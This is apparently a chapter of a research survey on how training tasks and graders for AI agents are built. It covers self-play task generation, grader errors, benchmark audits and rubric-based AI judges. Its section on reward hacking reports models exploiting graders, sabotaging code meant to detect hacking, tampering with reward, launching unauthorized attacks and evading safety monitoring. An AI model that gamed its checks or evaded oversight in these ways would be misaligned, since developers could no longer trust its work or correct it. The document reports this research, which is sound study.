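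Explorer-Zero's proposer also earns 0.3 for each subtask and 0.3 for each kind of action it uses. Three subtasks are worth almost as much as perfect difficulty, which gives the proposer an incentive to add unnecessary ones. Liu and colleagues tested for this and found that a larger share of its steps contributed to the final task with the subtask reward than without it. But their examples show smaller faults. In a task about making a music playlist, the proposer saved logging in as a subtask, against its instructions. It also saved "create a playlist and add songs" before adding any songs, so a solver would get credit for that step with an empty playlist. The validity rules reject repeated subtasks and instructions that name things the proposer never touched, but they did not reject either of these subtasks.

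The table gives the percentage of test tasks that the trained models completed. The AppWorld model has 30 billion parameters, and the others have 4 billion. ScienceWorld is a text-based science environment.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.14 | 7.03 | 25.15 |
| Self-play only | 85.07 | 42.92 | 59.67 |
| Human-written tasks only | 95.71 | 49.63 | 62.65 |
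| Self-play, then human-written tasks | 98.57 | 63.26 | 69.20 |

On AppWorld, self-play came within three points of training on human-written tasks. That gap could be noise, because scores varied by two to five points between repeated evaluations. The gaps were larger in the other two environments. But the human-written training tasks come from the same benchmarks as the test tasks, which gives them an advantage. This is decent evidence that, once someone has built an environment, a model can write training tasks for it that are nearly as useful as people's.

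Self-play followed by training on human-written tasks worked best everywhere. Some of that gain may come from extra computing, because the combined run had 200 steps of self-play before its 150 steps on human-written tasks. Even so, the human-written tasks added almost ten points on AppWorld after self-play, so they contained something that self-play had not provided, even if that was only the style of the test.

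Exploring the apps before writing tasks made a large difference. A proposer that wrote AppWorld tasks only from a description of the apps produced a solver that scored 29.46%, barely better than no training. Exploring first raised the score to 45.83%, and adding subtasks raised it to the full method's 59.67%. The self-play run took about 29 hours on a machine with eight high-end chips. Liu and colleagues say AppWorld's creators reported five months of human effort on its data, although some of that effort presumably went into the starting databases, which self-play also uses.

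### Letting a model choose the mix

Developers also have to decide how many tasks of each kind to use. Usually a researcher looks at what the model got wrong and adjusts the mix before the next round of training. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave this job to the 4-billion-parameter model being trained.

The tasks are grid maps on which several characters must reach their goals without colliding or falling into holes. A program generates the maps from 24 numbers, three for each of eight map sizes: the share of maps that are that size, the share of cells that are holes, and the share of maps on which a character has to wait for another to pass. The first round used random settings. The model then received a count of its failures by type and map size, and wrote the settings for the next 4,000 maps. It did the same before the third round.

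The model trained on maps with two characters, and the test used three, four or five. With three characters, it produced valid routes on 51.67% of maps, compared with 40.42% for the same model trained on fixed random settings and 45.21% when the untrained model chose the settings. The untrained model's first redesign dropped the four largest map sizes. The model in training kept them but cut the share of the largest maps to 5% and then 3%, since it was learning little from them. A researcher who had worked out the no-signal formula might well have done the same.

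Chen and colleagues also report that their model beat several much larger ones, including GPT-5.4 at 32.50% and Kimi K2.5 at 46.17%. They describe the larger models as rival designers of training environments, but the results seem to show those models solving the maps themselves. A small model trained on one puzzle may well beat a general model at that puzzle without being better at designing training. A baseline in which a person adjusted the settings between rounds would have been more useful, since the method is supposed to take over that job, but none was included.

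The results also depended heavily on what people chose to show the model. When its prompt included full details of the training algorithm, the score fell from 51.67% to 38.83%, which is worse than random settings. Chen and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt and chose the best one using the same benchmarks they report results on, so the true advantage is probably smaller. The grid world also made the job unusually simple, since the model could change 24 numbers but couldn't invent a new kind of obstacle or alter the reward. Designing accounting tasks, by contrast, first requires someone to think of including cases such as refunds.

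### A production pipeline

All of these experiments used small models, but commercial developers now generate tasks in a similar way. DeepSeek (2026) described its pipeline in a September report on the model V4.1-Flash. For coding tasks, AI agents do most of the work that the accountant, the engineer and the second accountant did in the double-payment example:

- A building agent takes a software project and checks whether it runs in an isolated container and whether a program can verify changes to it. It then picks a starting point, designs a task and lists what the tests must check.
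- Another agent sets up the container, writes the tests and the instruction, and removes anything that would give away the solution.
- Several agents attempt the task.
- An inspecting agent reads through the environment and the attempts, looking for factual errors, tests that don't match the instruction, and ways to cheat.
- If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them, adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard, and sends the task back for another inspection.

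The solving agents replace a blind solve, but they may not catch the same problems. The second accountant exposed the refund problem by reading the instruction differently from the first. Agents that run on the same model, or on models with similar training, may all read an ambiguous instruction the same way and agree on an answer that an accountant would dispute. DeepSeek does recheck its tasks whenever it uses them in a new training run, because new attempts can reveal old faults.

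DeepSeek also trains a model specifically to construct tasks, and rewards it for their difficulty and correctness. A task is correct if its instruction, environment and grader have no critical flaws. The correctness reward addresses the weakness in the self-play rules, under which a flawed task can pass for a hard one. The report doesn't give a formula for either reward, and it calls the model's ability to construct its own tasks "far from perfect".

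DeepSeek credits improvements in its generated data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training. Its developers kept their training algorithm the same, which leaves few other explanations. But the claim covers only post-training. V4.1-Flash also has a new architecture and new pretraining, so nobody can attribute its whole improvement over its predecessor (from 54.4% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a test of software tasks) to the generated data and environments. The result supports the view that better tasks now matter more than cleverer algorithms, but DeepSeek reports no comparison between generated and human-written tasks, so it doesn't show whether people or AI systems should write them.

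People also supply much of the pipeline's raw material. Some coding tasks start from public GitHub projects, mostly written by people, and others start from the coding sessions of employees and outside partners. For office tasks, employees and partners use the latest model in their ordinary work and can choose to send back records of that use. The pipeline builds imitation tools that behave like the real ones in those records. Employees also report cases where the model failed, and the pipeline recreates the circumstances so the model can practise on them.

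If an accountant at a partner company asked the model to look for double payments and it missed one, that failure could become a training task without the accountant writing it. The accountant's knowledge would still matter, because somebody would have to notice the mistake.

### Broken tasks

DeepSeek doesn't report how many of its tasks fail inspection, but Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured this for generated websites in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (August 2026). They studied 500 sites, including imitation shops, banks and government services, with 6,842 tasks between them. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Individual pages looked plausible, but links led nowhere, the same item had different details on different pages, and some processes lacked a button or a step. The average site had 12.4 defects, of which 4.9 blocked a task.

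Fixed rules, such as checking that every link works, raised the share of workable tasks only to 53.2%. Using one AI model to look for every kind of defect raised it to 70.4%. The full method raised it to 94.8%, taking an average of 18 minutes per site. It combines fixed rules with AI checkers that each look for a different kind of defect, and it repairs only the faulty parts, starting with those that other repairs depend on. It stops when every task has a working sequence of steps. Success is measured in nearly the same way, so a high score is partly guaranteed. Better evidence comes from trials in which people completed 36.9% of the raw tasks and 91.4% of the repaired ones.

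Broken tasks also had a large effect on training. Zhang and colleagues trained a very small web agent, with under 10 million parameters, and tested it on generated sites it hadn't seen. It completed 58.7% of tasks after training on fully checked sites, but only 38.5% when the researchers left out the AI check for whether tasks were possible. Without that check, the share of workable tasks fell from 94.8% to 75.6%, so losing a fifth of the workable tasks lowered the agent's success rate by about a third. An impossible task only wastes computing when the grader is pass-or-fail, but this agent also earned rewards for partial progress, and on a broken site those rewards can reinforce the wrong actions.

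Another approach is to plan the solution before creating the data. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that first plans the answer, the evidence needed to reach it and the grading criteria. In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are "hitting the mark this quarter". The plan requires the model to find the delivery records, work out the share that arrived on time, and compare it with the right company standard. The system then builds the tables and adds traps, such as an 85% standard for a different measure and a delivery log that shows only 50 rows at a time. Finally, it calculates from the finished tables that 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time, which is below the 90% standard.

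Planning the solution first didn't prevent faults. Noronha and colleagues generated 350 difficult office tasks, ran Claude Opus 4.6 on each one eight times, and called a task hard if its average score was below 0.30. At first, 57% of the tasks (about 200) were hard. After three rounds of repairs and removals, 39% of the remaining 280 (about 109) were hard, so much of the original difficulty came from defects. A model rewarded only for writing tasks with low pass rates would have earned credit for many of the defective ones.

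The repaired set was still harder than a set of 300 tasks that human experts wrote for the same tools, 21.5% of which were hard. This doesn't make it better for training, because a model needs both successes and failures to learn from. Only 10% of the generated tasks had average scores in the middle range, between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with 12.4% of the experts' tasks. With gentler settings, AutoGym put 34.7% of its tasks in that range, which would probably make them more useful for training Opus 4.6 even though fewer were hard. Noronha and colleagues haven't tested this, since their only training experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model and a different set of tasks.

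Generation cost about $2 to $4 per task, around a hundredth of the lowest typical price for a human-written one. That doesn't include the time of the human inspectors who checked every office task the system kept. At the $86 an hour that Mercor's experts averaged in January, ten minutes of checking would add about $14 per task, several times the cost of generating it.

### Replaced or moved

People still supplied something essential in each of these projects.

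| Source | What AI did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Wrote and solved programming puzzles | The Python environment, three kinds of puzzle, validity rules, one example program, the tests |
| Liu and colleagues | Explored, set tasks, saved the states used for checking | The simulated apps and households, starting data, validity rules, reward weights, the tests |
| Chen and colleagues | Chose 24 settings for each new round | The map generator, the reward, design guidelines, the choice of what to show the model, the tests |
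| DeepSeek | Built, attempted, inspected and repaired tasks | Records of real work, failure reports, public code, the definition of a good task |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generated websites and tasks, found and repaired most defects | Site descriptions, the list of defect types, fixed rules, human trials |
| Noronha and colleagues | Planned solutions, built data and graders, made repairs | The tools, difficulty settings, inspection of every office task kept |

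There is fairly strong evidence that AI systems have replaced people in writing individual tasks wherever a program or a saved state can check the result. People now build environments, decide what counts as a valid task, and check samples or finished sets. That work may need far fewer people, since one set of rules can govern any number of tasks, but none of these sources reports the hours involved. It also needs different people. For example, an engineer who writes validity rules is unlikely to be the linguist whose rubric project ended.

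The remaining human work could also be automated. People built the apps that Explorer-Zero used, but AI systems generated the websites and the AutoGym data from short descriptions. Most inspection is now automatic too. Human inspectors and trial users mainly provide independent evidence that the automatic checks work, and developers may want less of that evidence as the checks improve.

Judging whether a task is worth doing at all is harder to automate. Liu and colleagues point out that their saved states measure whether the solver completed a task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate. In AppWorld, the grader checks only apps that the instruction mentions and the proposer changed, so a solver could do the task, delete something in another app and still get full marks. The proposer's mistakes can also become part of the standard. In the shop's accounting software, a proposer could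 pay an invoice twice, save the result and set the double payment as the task, and a solver that repeated it would score 1.

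## Automatic checks and how models exploit them

A program can score work by comparing the result with a saved state, running tests, or checking a proof. Each method bases the score on something the program can observe, which may not be quite what the task's author wanted.

Tests run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The shop's page-count function has two tests, one with 45 products and one with 40. A function that returns 3 for 45 products and 2 for every other number would pass both, but it would give a shop with 1,000 products only two pages.

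Office tasks often don't produce a function the grader can run, so the grader inspects what the model leaves behind. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent on an agent that operates a computer through its screen, notes that this evidence may be in the user's files, an application's settings, a database or the operating system. If the accountant asked a model to flag double payments in the accounting software, the grader would look for the flags in the database. The model could use any method to add them, which is useful because there are many good ones.

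A proof checker reads a precise mathematical statement along with a proof, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. For the page-count function, the statement could be that for any number of products $n$, starting from zero, the returned number of pages $r$ satisfies

$$20r \ge n \quad \text{and} \quad 20(r-1) < n$$

The first condition means the pages have room for all the products, and the second means that with one page fewer, they wouldn't all fit. A function that works only for 45 and 40 products can't pass, because the proof has to cover every $n$.

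### Passing bad work and failing good work

A grader can err by passing bad work or by failing good work. In training, passing bad work makes the model more likely to repeat it. Failing good work pushes the model away from a correct approach or, if the grader fails every attempt, teaches it nothing.

Tencent's developers require every grader to meet a condition that catches some of these errors. If $R$ is the grader's score, $E_0$ is the state in which the model starts and $E^*$ is a finished state that the task's creator has produced, then

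$$R(E_0) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad R(E^*) = 1$$

The grader must fail the starting state and pass the finished one. This rules out a grader that passes everything, a task already complete when the model begins, and a grader so strict that it rejects the reference solution.

However, the condition covers only two of the many states a model can reach. Suppose the grader for the double-payment task checks only whether the reported total is $1,950. It fails the starting state, which contains no answer, and passes the accountant's finished answer, but it would also pass a model that listed the wrong invoices next to the right total.

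The condition also can't detect a misunderstanding shared by the grader and the reference solution. If both ignore the refund on the $650 payment, they will still agree. In its pipeline, Tencent tries to prevent this by having one AI agent build the environment and the finished state, and another write the grader from the task's specification, without relying on how the first agent reached its solution.

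The pipeline then tests each grader with two more states. The grader should reject the first, a plausible but wrong result made by altering a correct one. For the accountant's task, this could be the right total with one invoice swapped for a genuine order. The grader should accept the second, a correct result that differs from the reference, such as the same invoices listed in reverse. If either test fails, the pipeline repairs the task and runs all the checks again.

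These tests address both kinds of error, but they cover only the mistakes that a person or an AI agent thought to try. During training, a model may make thousands of attempts and come across others. Tencent therefore also uses real attempts to find faults, including graders that reward shortcuts.

### Why exploits matter more on harder tasks

Suppose a model exploits a flaw in the grader in 1% of its attempts and solves the task honestly in 5%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 60 earn a reward, and 50 of those (83%) are honest solutions. Now suppose the model exploits the same flaw just as often on a harder task, but solves that task honestly only 0.5% of the time. Then 15 attempts earn a reward, and only 5 of those (33%) are honest solutions. Most of the rewards on the harder task go to cheating, even though the grader is no worse.

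If $h$ is the rate of honest solutions and $e$ is the rate of exploits, then

$$\text{genuine share of rewarded attempts} = \frac{h}{h+e}$$

The effect on training also depends on how the successes are distributed among groups of attempts. The last column of this table shows the share of 64-attempt groups in which every success is an exploit, counting only groups with at least one success. These figures are calculated assuming that attempts are independent and the exploit rate is always 1%.

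| Honest solutions | Pass rate | Genuine share of successes | Groups rewarding only exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 83% | 2% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% | 35% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 33% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% | 88% |

The training procedure makes this worse because it reinforces rare successes most strongly. A single success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of √63, or about +7.9. If that success was an exploit, training strongly reinforces cheating and does nothing to reinforce solving the task. As cheating becomes more common, the share of successes that are genuine falls further unless honest solutions increase just as fast. Some exploits also work on many tasks, so training can reinforce them far more often than the solution to any one task.

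These numbers complicate the advice to use tasks with pass rates of at least 2 or 3%. A 2% pass rate could mean that the model solves the task honestly 2% of the time, or that half of its successes are exploits. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." A blind solve can't confirm this, because it shows only that an honest solution exists. A person or another system has to look at how the model succeeded.

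Developers sometimes test for cheating by giving a model impossible tasks, on which no success can be genuine. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on impossible coding problems 37.5% of the time in one version of the test and 20% in another, the lowest rates of any model in the comparison. Training a model on an impossible task with a pass-or-fail grader therefore teaches it to cheat if it can exploit the grader, and only wastes computing if it can't.

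Graders have to improve as tasks get harder. If honest solutions become ten times rarer, the exploit rate has to fall tenfold to keep the same share of successes genuine. This is difficult because the models that can attempt harder tasks are also better at finding flaws in graders.

### Cheating in real training runs

DeepSeek reports that agents frequently attempted reward hacking while it trained V4.1-Flash. Some exploited security flaws in the software around them, and some obtained answers they weren't supposed to have. Others broke their environments by accident. DeepSeek responded by limiting what each agent's environment could access, and now counts a crash the agent causes as a failed attempt.

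The problem continued after training. When DeepSeek evaluated the finished model on coding tasks, it restricted internet access and removed files that might contain answers, but still saw the model look for ways around the tests. DeepSeek's account shows that the problem exists at a major developer, but it doesn't report how often any of this happened.

Cheating also seems to be growing more complex, with exploits that involve more steps, according to several sources cited in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a nonprofit that warns of extinction risks from AI. The overview also describes models that cheat despite being told not to, sometimes while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning. In one study it cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale for the exploit. A developer who reads the reasoning could catch many such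 cases, but would need another method for the other 28%.

Cheating can become more elaborate without becoming more frequent. Barber and Denain wrote in early 2026 that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year. Cheating can become both rarer and more elaborate if developers are fixing the easy exploits.

### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking can waste money and produce bad code. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) tested whether a model that learns to cheat also starts to misbehave in other ways.

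The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own production training, which they had picked because a model could exploit them. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage work and pretend to share its developers' aims, although the training had not rewarded those behaviours. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

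One explanation is that a model learns from ordinary text that cheating tends to go with other bad conduct, so training it to cheat may make it more likely to act like the sort of character who cheats.

The study also tested remedies. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked, as did safety training on more varied situations. A more counterintuitive remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This fits the explanation above, since cheating with permission has less to do with being a dishonest character.

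The study is good evidence that reward hacking can cause wider misbehaviour. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers made cheating unusually likely by describing exploits to the model and choosing environments with known flaws.

Anthropic followed this up in 2026 with *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. Researchers trained a model the size of Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. But it behaved well in tests with no clear grader. This suggests that it was pursuing reward and was willing to do harmful things to get it, rather than having a general tendency to misbehave. A developer who tested the model only in situations with nothing to score could therefore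 miss the problem.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) again found that misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, but not in models that never learned to hack. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment in the hacking models to about the level of those that never hacked.

Researchers in that study also tried another way to get the benefit of inoculation. They trained a model on artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this and defended the view under hostile questioning and in debate. But reward hacking still led to misalignment, which is why the title describes the beliefs as shallow. Developers therefore can't assume that changing a model's stated beliefs about reward hacking will prevent the misalignment that results from it.

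Even remedies that appear to work need careful testing. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour behind contextual triggers, so a model might behave well in most tests but misbehave when it meets a particular cue. Similarly, after the chat-only safety training in Anthropic's first study, the misbehaviour appeared only in agent work.

### When people write the checks

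SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI coding, shows how hard it is for people to write and inspect graders well, even with a lot of effort.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. Its graders are the tests that accompanied those fixes. Because many of the tasks had faults, OpenAI organized a review in 2024, in which experts examined 1,699 problems and kept 500 for the Verified version. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part, with three reviewing each problem. Epoch AI had estimated that errors remained in 5 to 10% of the problems, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

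In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of the code and rejected other correct solutions.
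- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

One problem was to write a tool that reads type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data it uses. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never gave that name, so a model could solve the problem and still fail because it chose another one. In another task, the tests covered all three bugs that the original fix had dealt with, but the description mentioned only one.

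The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that o3 struggled with, and those are more likely to be broken. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, so even if the other 362 had no faults, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty, which is well above Epoch AI's estimate.

OpenAI's other reason was *contamination*, meaning that models had seen some of the problems and answers during training. For some tasks, every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original human fix or specific details of the problem description. Contamination can also help a model pass an over-strict test that a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned when the real project had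 added it.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, and contamination may explain passes on others.

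Some tests were wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a project in which programmers had accidentally made "is not one of" work the same way as "is one of". They later fixed the bug, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix, so a model that implements the operation correctly will fail.

This audit also compared human reviewers with AI agents. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes through. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. AI agents seem useful for finding broken tasks, but they may miss faults that let bad work pass, and a model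 in training can exploit those faults.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro by Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE. In the audit, SWE-bench Pro's graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an obvious interest in this comparison, and it used an AI judge to decide which solutions were correct.

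If the figures are roughly right, they matter a lot for training on hard tasks. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 attempts are correct. With SWE-bench Pro's error rates, the grader would pass 38 of those along with about 81 wrong ones, so only 32% of the rewarded attempts would be correct. With DeepSWE's rates, about 95% would be. Wrong attempts can be rewarded without any cheating, because the grader also passes honest mistakes that it fails to detect.

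Passing the tests also doesn't mean that programmers would want the code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't solve the problem. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, though a human programmer usually would.

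That result already allows for disagreement among the maintainers, who approved only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. Replacing the tests with one reviewer's decision would therefore have introduced many errors of its own.

Much of the trouble with these benchmarks comes from reusing tests that programmers wrote to check one particular fix, often after long discussions that the model never sees. The tests weren't designed to recognise every correct solution to a short description. Developers who turn public code into training tasks have the same problem, and they probably give each task less attention than these benchmarks received.

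### What a proof can settle

Formal verification almost entirely removes one of the two errors. A programmer writes a *specification*, which states the allowed inputs and what the program must do with them. A checker then accepts the program only with a proof that it meets the specification for every allowed input. If the checker works properly, it won't pass a program that breaks the specification.

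Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, used this for self-play. A proposer writes specifications, and a solver with 3 billion parameters makes ten attempts to write a program and a proof for each one. The solver then trains on the attempts that pass a checker called Verus. The proposer writes more specifications, using earlier ones marked from "easy" to "impossible" as examples. The process starts with 274 specifications derived from human-written problems.

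On a separate set of programming problems, the trained solver's first attempt passed the checker 25.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for a version trained only on the starting specifications. On a second set, the scores were 16.2% and 11.0%.

The solver's performance depended heavily on the checking. When the researchers trained it on all of its attempts, including the failures, its score on the first set fell from 25.3% to 11.3%. Removing the difficulty labels lowered it only to 23.0%. However, this experiment compared checking by proof to no checking, so it doesn't show how much better proofs are than ordinary tests, which would also have filtered out many bad programs.

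Verus can still reject a correct program, because it cannot always confirm that a program meets its specification. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained the solver only on successes. A method that also learned from failures, such as the one in *DeepSeekMath*, could have pushed the solver away from correct programs that Verus had rejected.

Proofs also don't show that the specification is right. Suppose the specification for the shop's page count has only the condition $20r \ge n$, which ensures that the pages have enough room. A function that gives every product its own page meets this condition, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. Adding the second condition rules out this function. Together, the two conditions also require a shop with no products to have zero pages instead of one empty page, a choice the author may not have noticed making.

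Wilf and colleagues' system checks that each proposed specification is well formed, and on average only 47.7% of the distinct ones were. It doesn't check whether anybody would want the program being specified. A solver can learn to write proofs from a pointless specification, so this matters little for practice problems but much more for programs someone intends to use.

The same division of work appears in mathematics. Suppose someone wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly two, but the formal statement only requires a difference of at most two and allows a prime to be paired with itself. Every prime then forms a pair with itself, so the statement follows from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. A checker will correctly accept that proof, even though it doesn't answer the intended question. Someone who knows the subject has to compare the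 formal statement with the intended one.

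## Judging work that has no automatic check

Nobody knows how to write a formal specification for a good legal memo. A program can't fully judge a research report, a flight booking or a refund either, as Brown explains in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a talk from Prime Intellect, which sells tools for training models. A program can confirm that a refund went through, but not that the customer deserved it. For work like this, developers need a grader that can read, but people are too slow and expensive to read every attempt.

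### From a memo to a number

Suppose the shop's supplier refuses to return one of the double payments, and the owner asks a model for a memo on how to get the money back. A lawyer writes a rubric of weighted criteria for scoring memos, an AI judge decides which criteria each memo meets, and software adds up the weights of those criteria.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts write such rubrics. The data company Scale AI recruited 182 legal and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 questions inspired by their own work, with 10 to 30 criteria for each. The expert assigned each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then chose a weight from that level's range, on a scale from +10 to −10. Each criterion had to cover a single point, be either true or false, and include all the information a judge needs to apply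 it. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

A short rubric for the shop's memo might look like this, with the verdicts on two memos:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the shop can reclaim money it paid by mistake | +10 | True | True |
| States the deadline for suing | +8 | True | True |
| Advises sending a written demand first | +5 | True | True |
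| Warns that the supplier may have a defence if it has spent the money | +4 | True | False |
| Mentions the small claims court | +3 | True | False |
| Advises holding back the money from the next invoice without checking the contract | −8 | False | False |

Rubric scoring varies in its details. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

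$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion true of the memo and 0 if not. A memo gains points for including what it should and for avoiding what it shouldn't. The weights here add up to 38, ignoring signs, so memo A scores 38/38 = 1.00 and memo B scores 31/38 = 0.82.

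Now suppose the real deadline is three years. Memo B gets this right, but memo A gives it as six years and cites a court case that doesn't exist. An owner who trusts memo A could lose the right to sue. The judge applied the criterion correctly, because it requires only that the memo state a deadline. Training will therefore push the model towards writing more memos like A.

The lawyer could reword the criterion as "States that the deadline for suing is three years". Memo A would then score 30/38 = 0.79, and memo B would win by one point. Memo A would still lose no points for the invented case. The lawyer could also add a criterion about invented cases, but nobody can list every mistake a memo might contain.

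### How closely AI judges agree with experts

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applied rubrics to medicine on a large scale. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). AI models generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians' rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the responses, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

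OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) evaluates office work by having experts compare finished pieces rather than score them against a rubric. Its 1,320 tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task has a request, usually with files, and a finished piece of work. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average, and each went through about five human reviews. Experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by models. This lets them respond to things that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as a confusing layout.

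But each comparison took over an hour. Testing one model took nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. These would cost about $170,000 at the $86 an hour that Mercor's experts averaged. Training R1-Zero required more than five million scores.

OpenAI therefore also trained an automatic grader to make the comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if it favored the model's work, 0 if it favored the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. The grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts. A coin flip would score 50%, so the grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. These figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably. OpenAI still recommends using human experts.

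More recent results are similar. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts and several AI judges mark the same answers to 101 tasks. They measured agreement with *macro-F1*, which first calculates a score for each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met":

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct uses of the verdict}}{2 \times \text{correct uses} + \text{wrong uses} + \text{missed uses}}$$

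and then averages the two. *LiveMedBench* (2026) explains that plain accuracy can mislead when one verdict is much more common. If an answer meets only 20 of 100 criteria, a judge that always chooses "not met" is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is just 0.44. On PRBench, the two best AI judges scored 0.80 against the experts, and the experts scored 0.81 against each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), published in November, puts AI judges at about 0.67 on 52 HealthBench cases, compared with 0.73 between physicians. For research reports, *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that a GPT-5.5 judge matched individual experts' choices 68% of the time, more often than two experts matched each other, though it tested only ten pairs of reports.

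An AI judge can often agree with an expert about as well as another expert would, but that is a low standard in fields where experts often disagree. In the Japanese part of *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of individual verdicts, and their overall scores for a case differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect answer gets 1. Researchers can also choose a lenient test. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts its AI grader if the 95% confidence interval for the grader's score includes the average score of three senior physicians. A smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the test easier to pass.

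How well an AI judge marks also depends on the kind of work. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that AI judges ranked answers much as people did when the criteria referred to visible features. Where human markers relied on overall impressions and disagreed among themselves, an AI judge could produce a realistic spread of marks without telling strong work from weak. Rubrics probably work largely because experts turn overall impressions into visible features before the judge starts marking.

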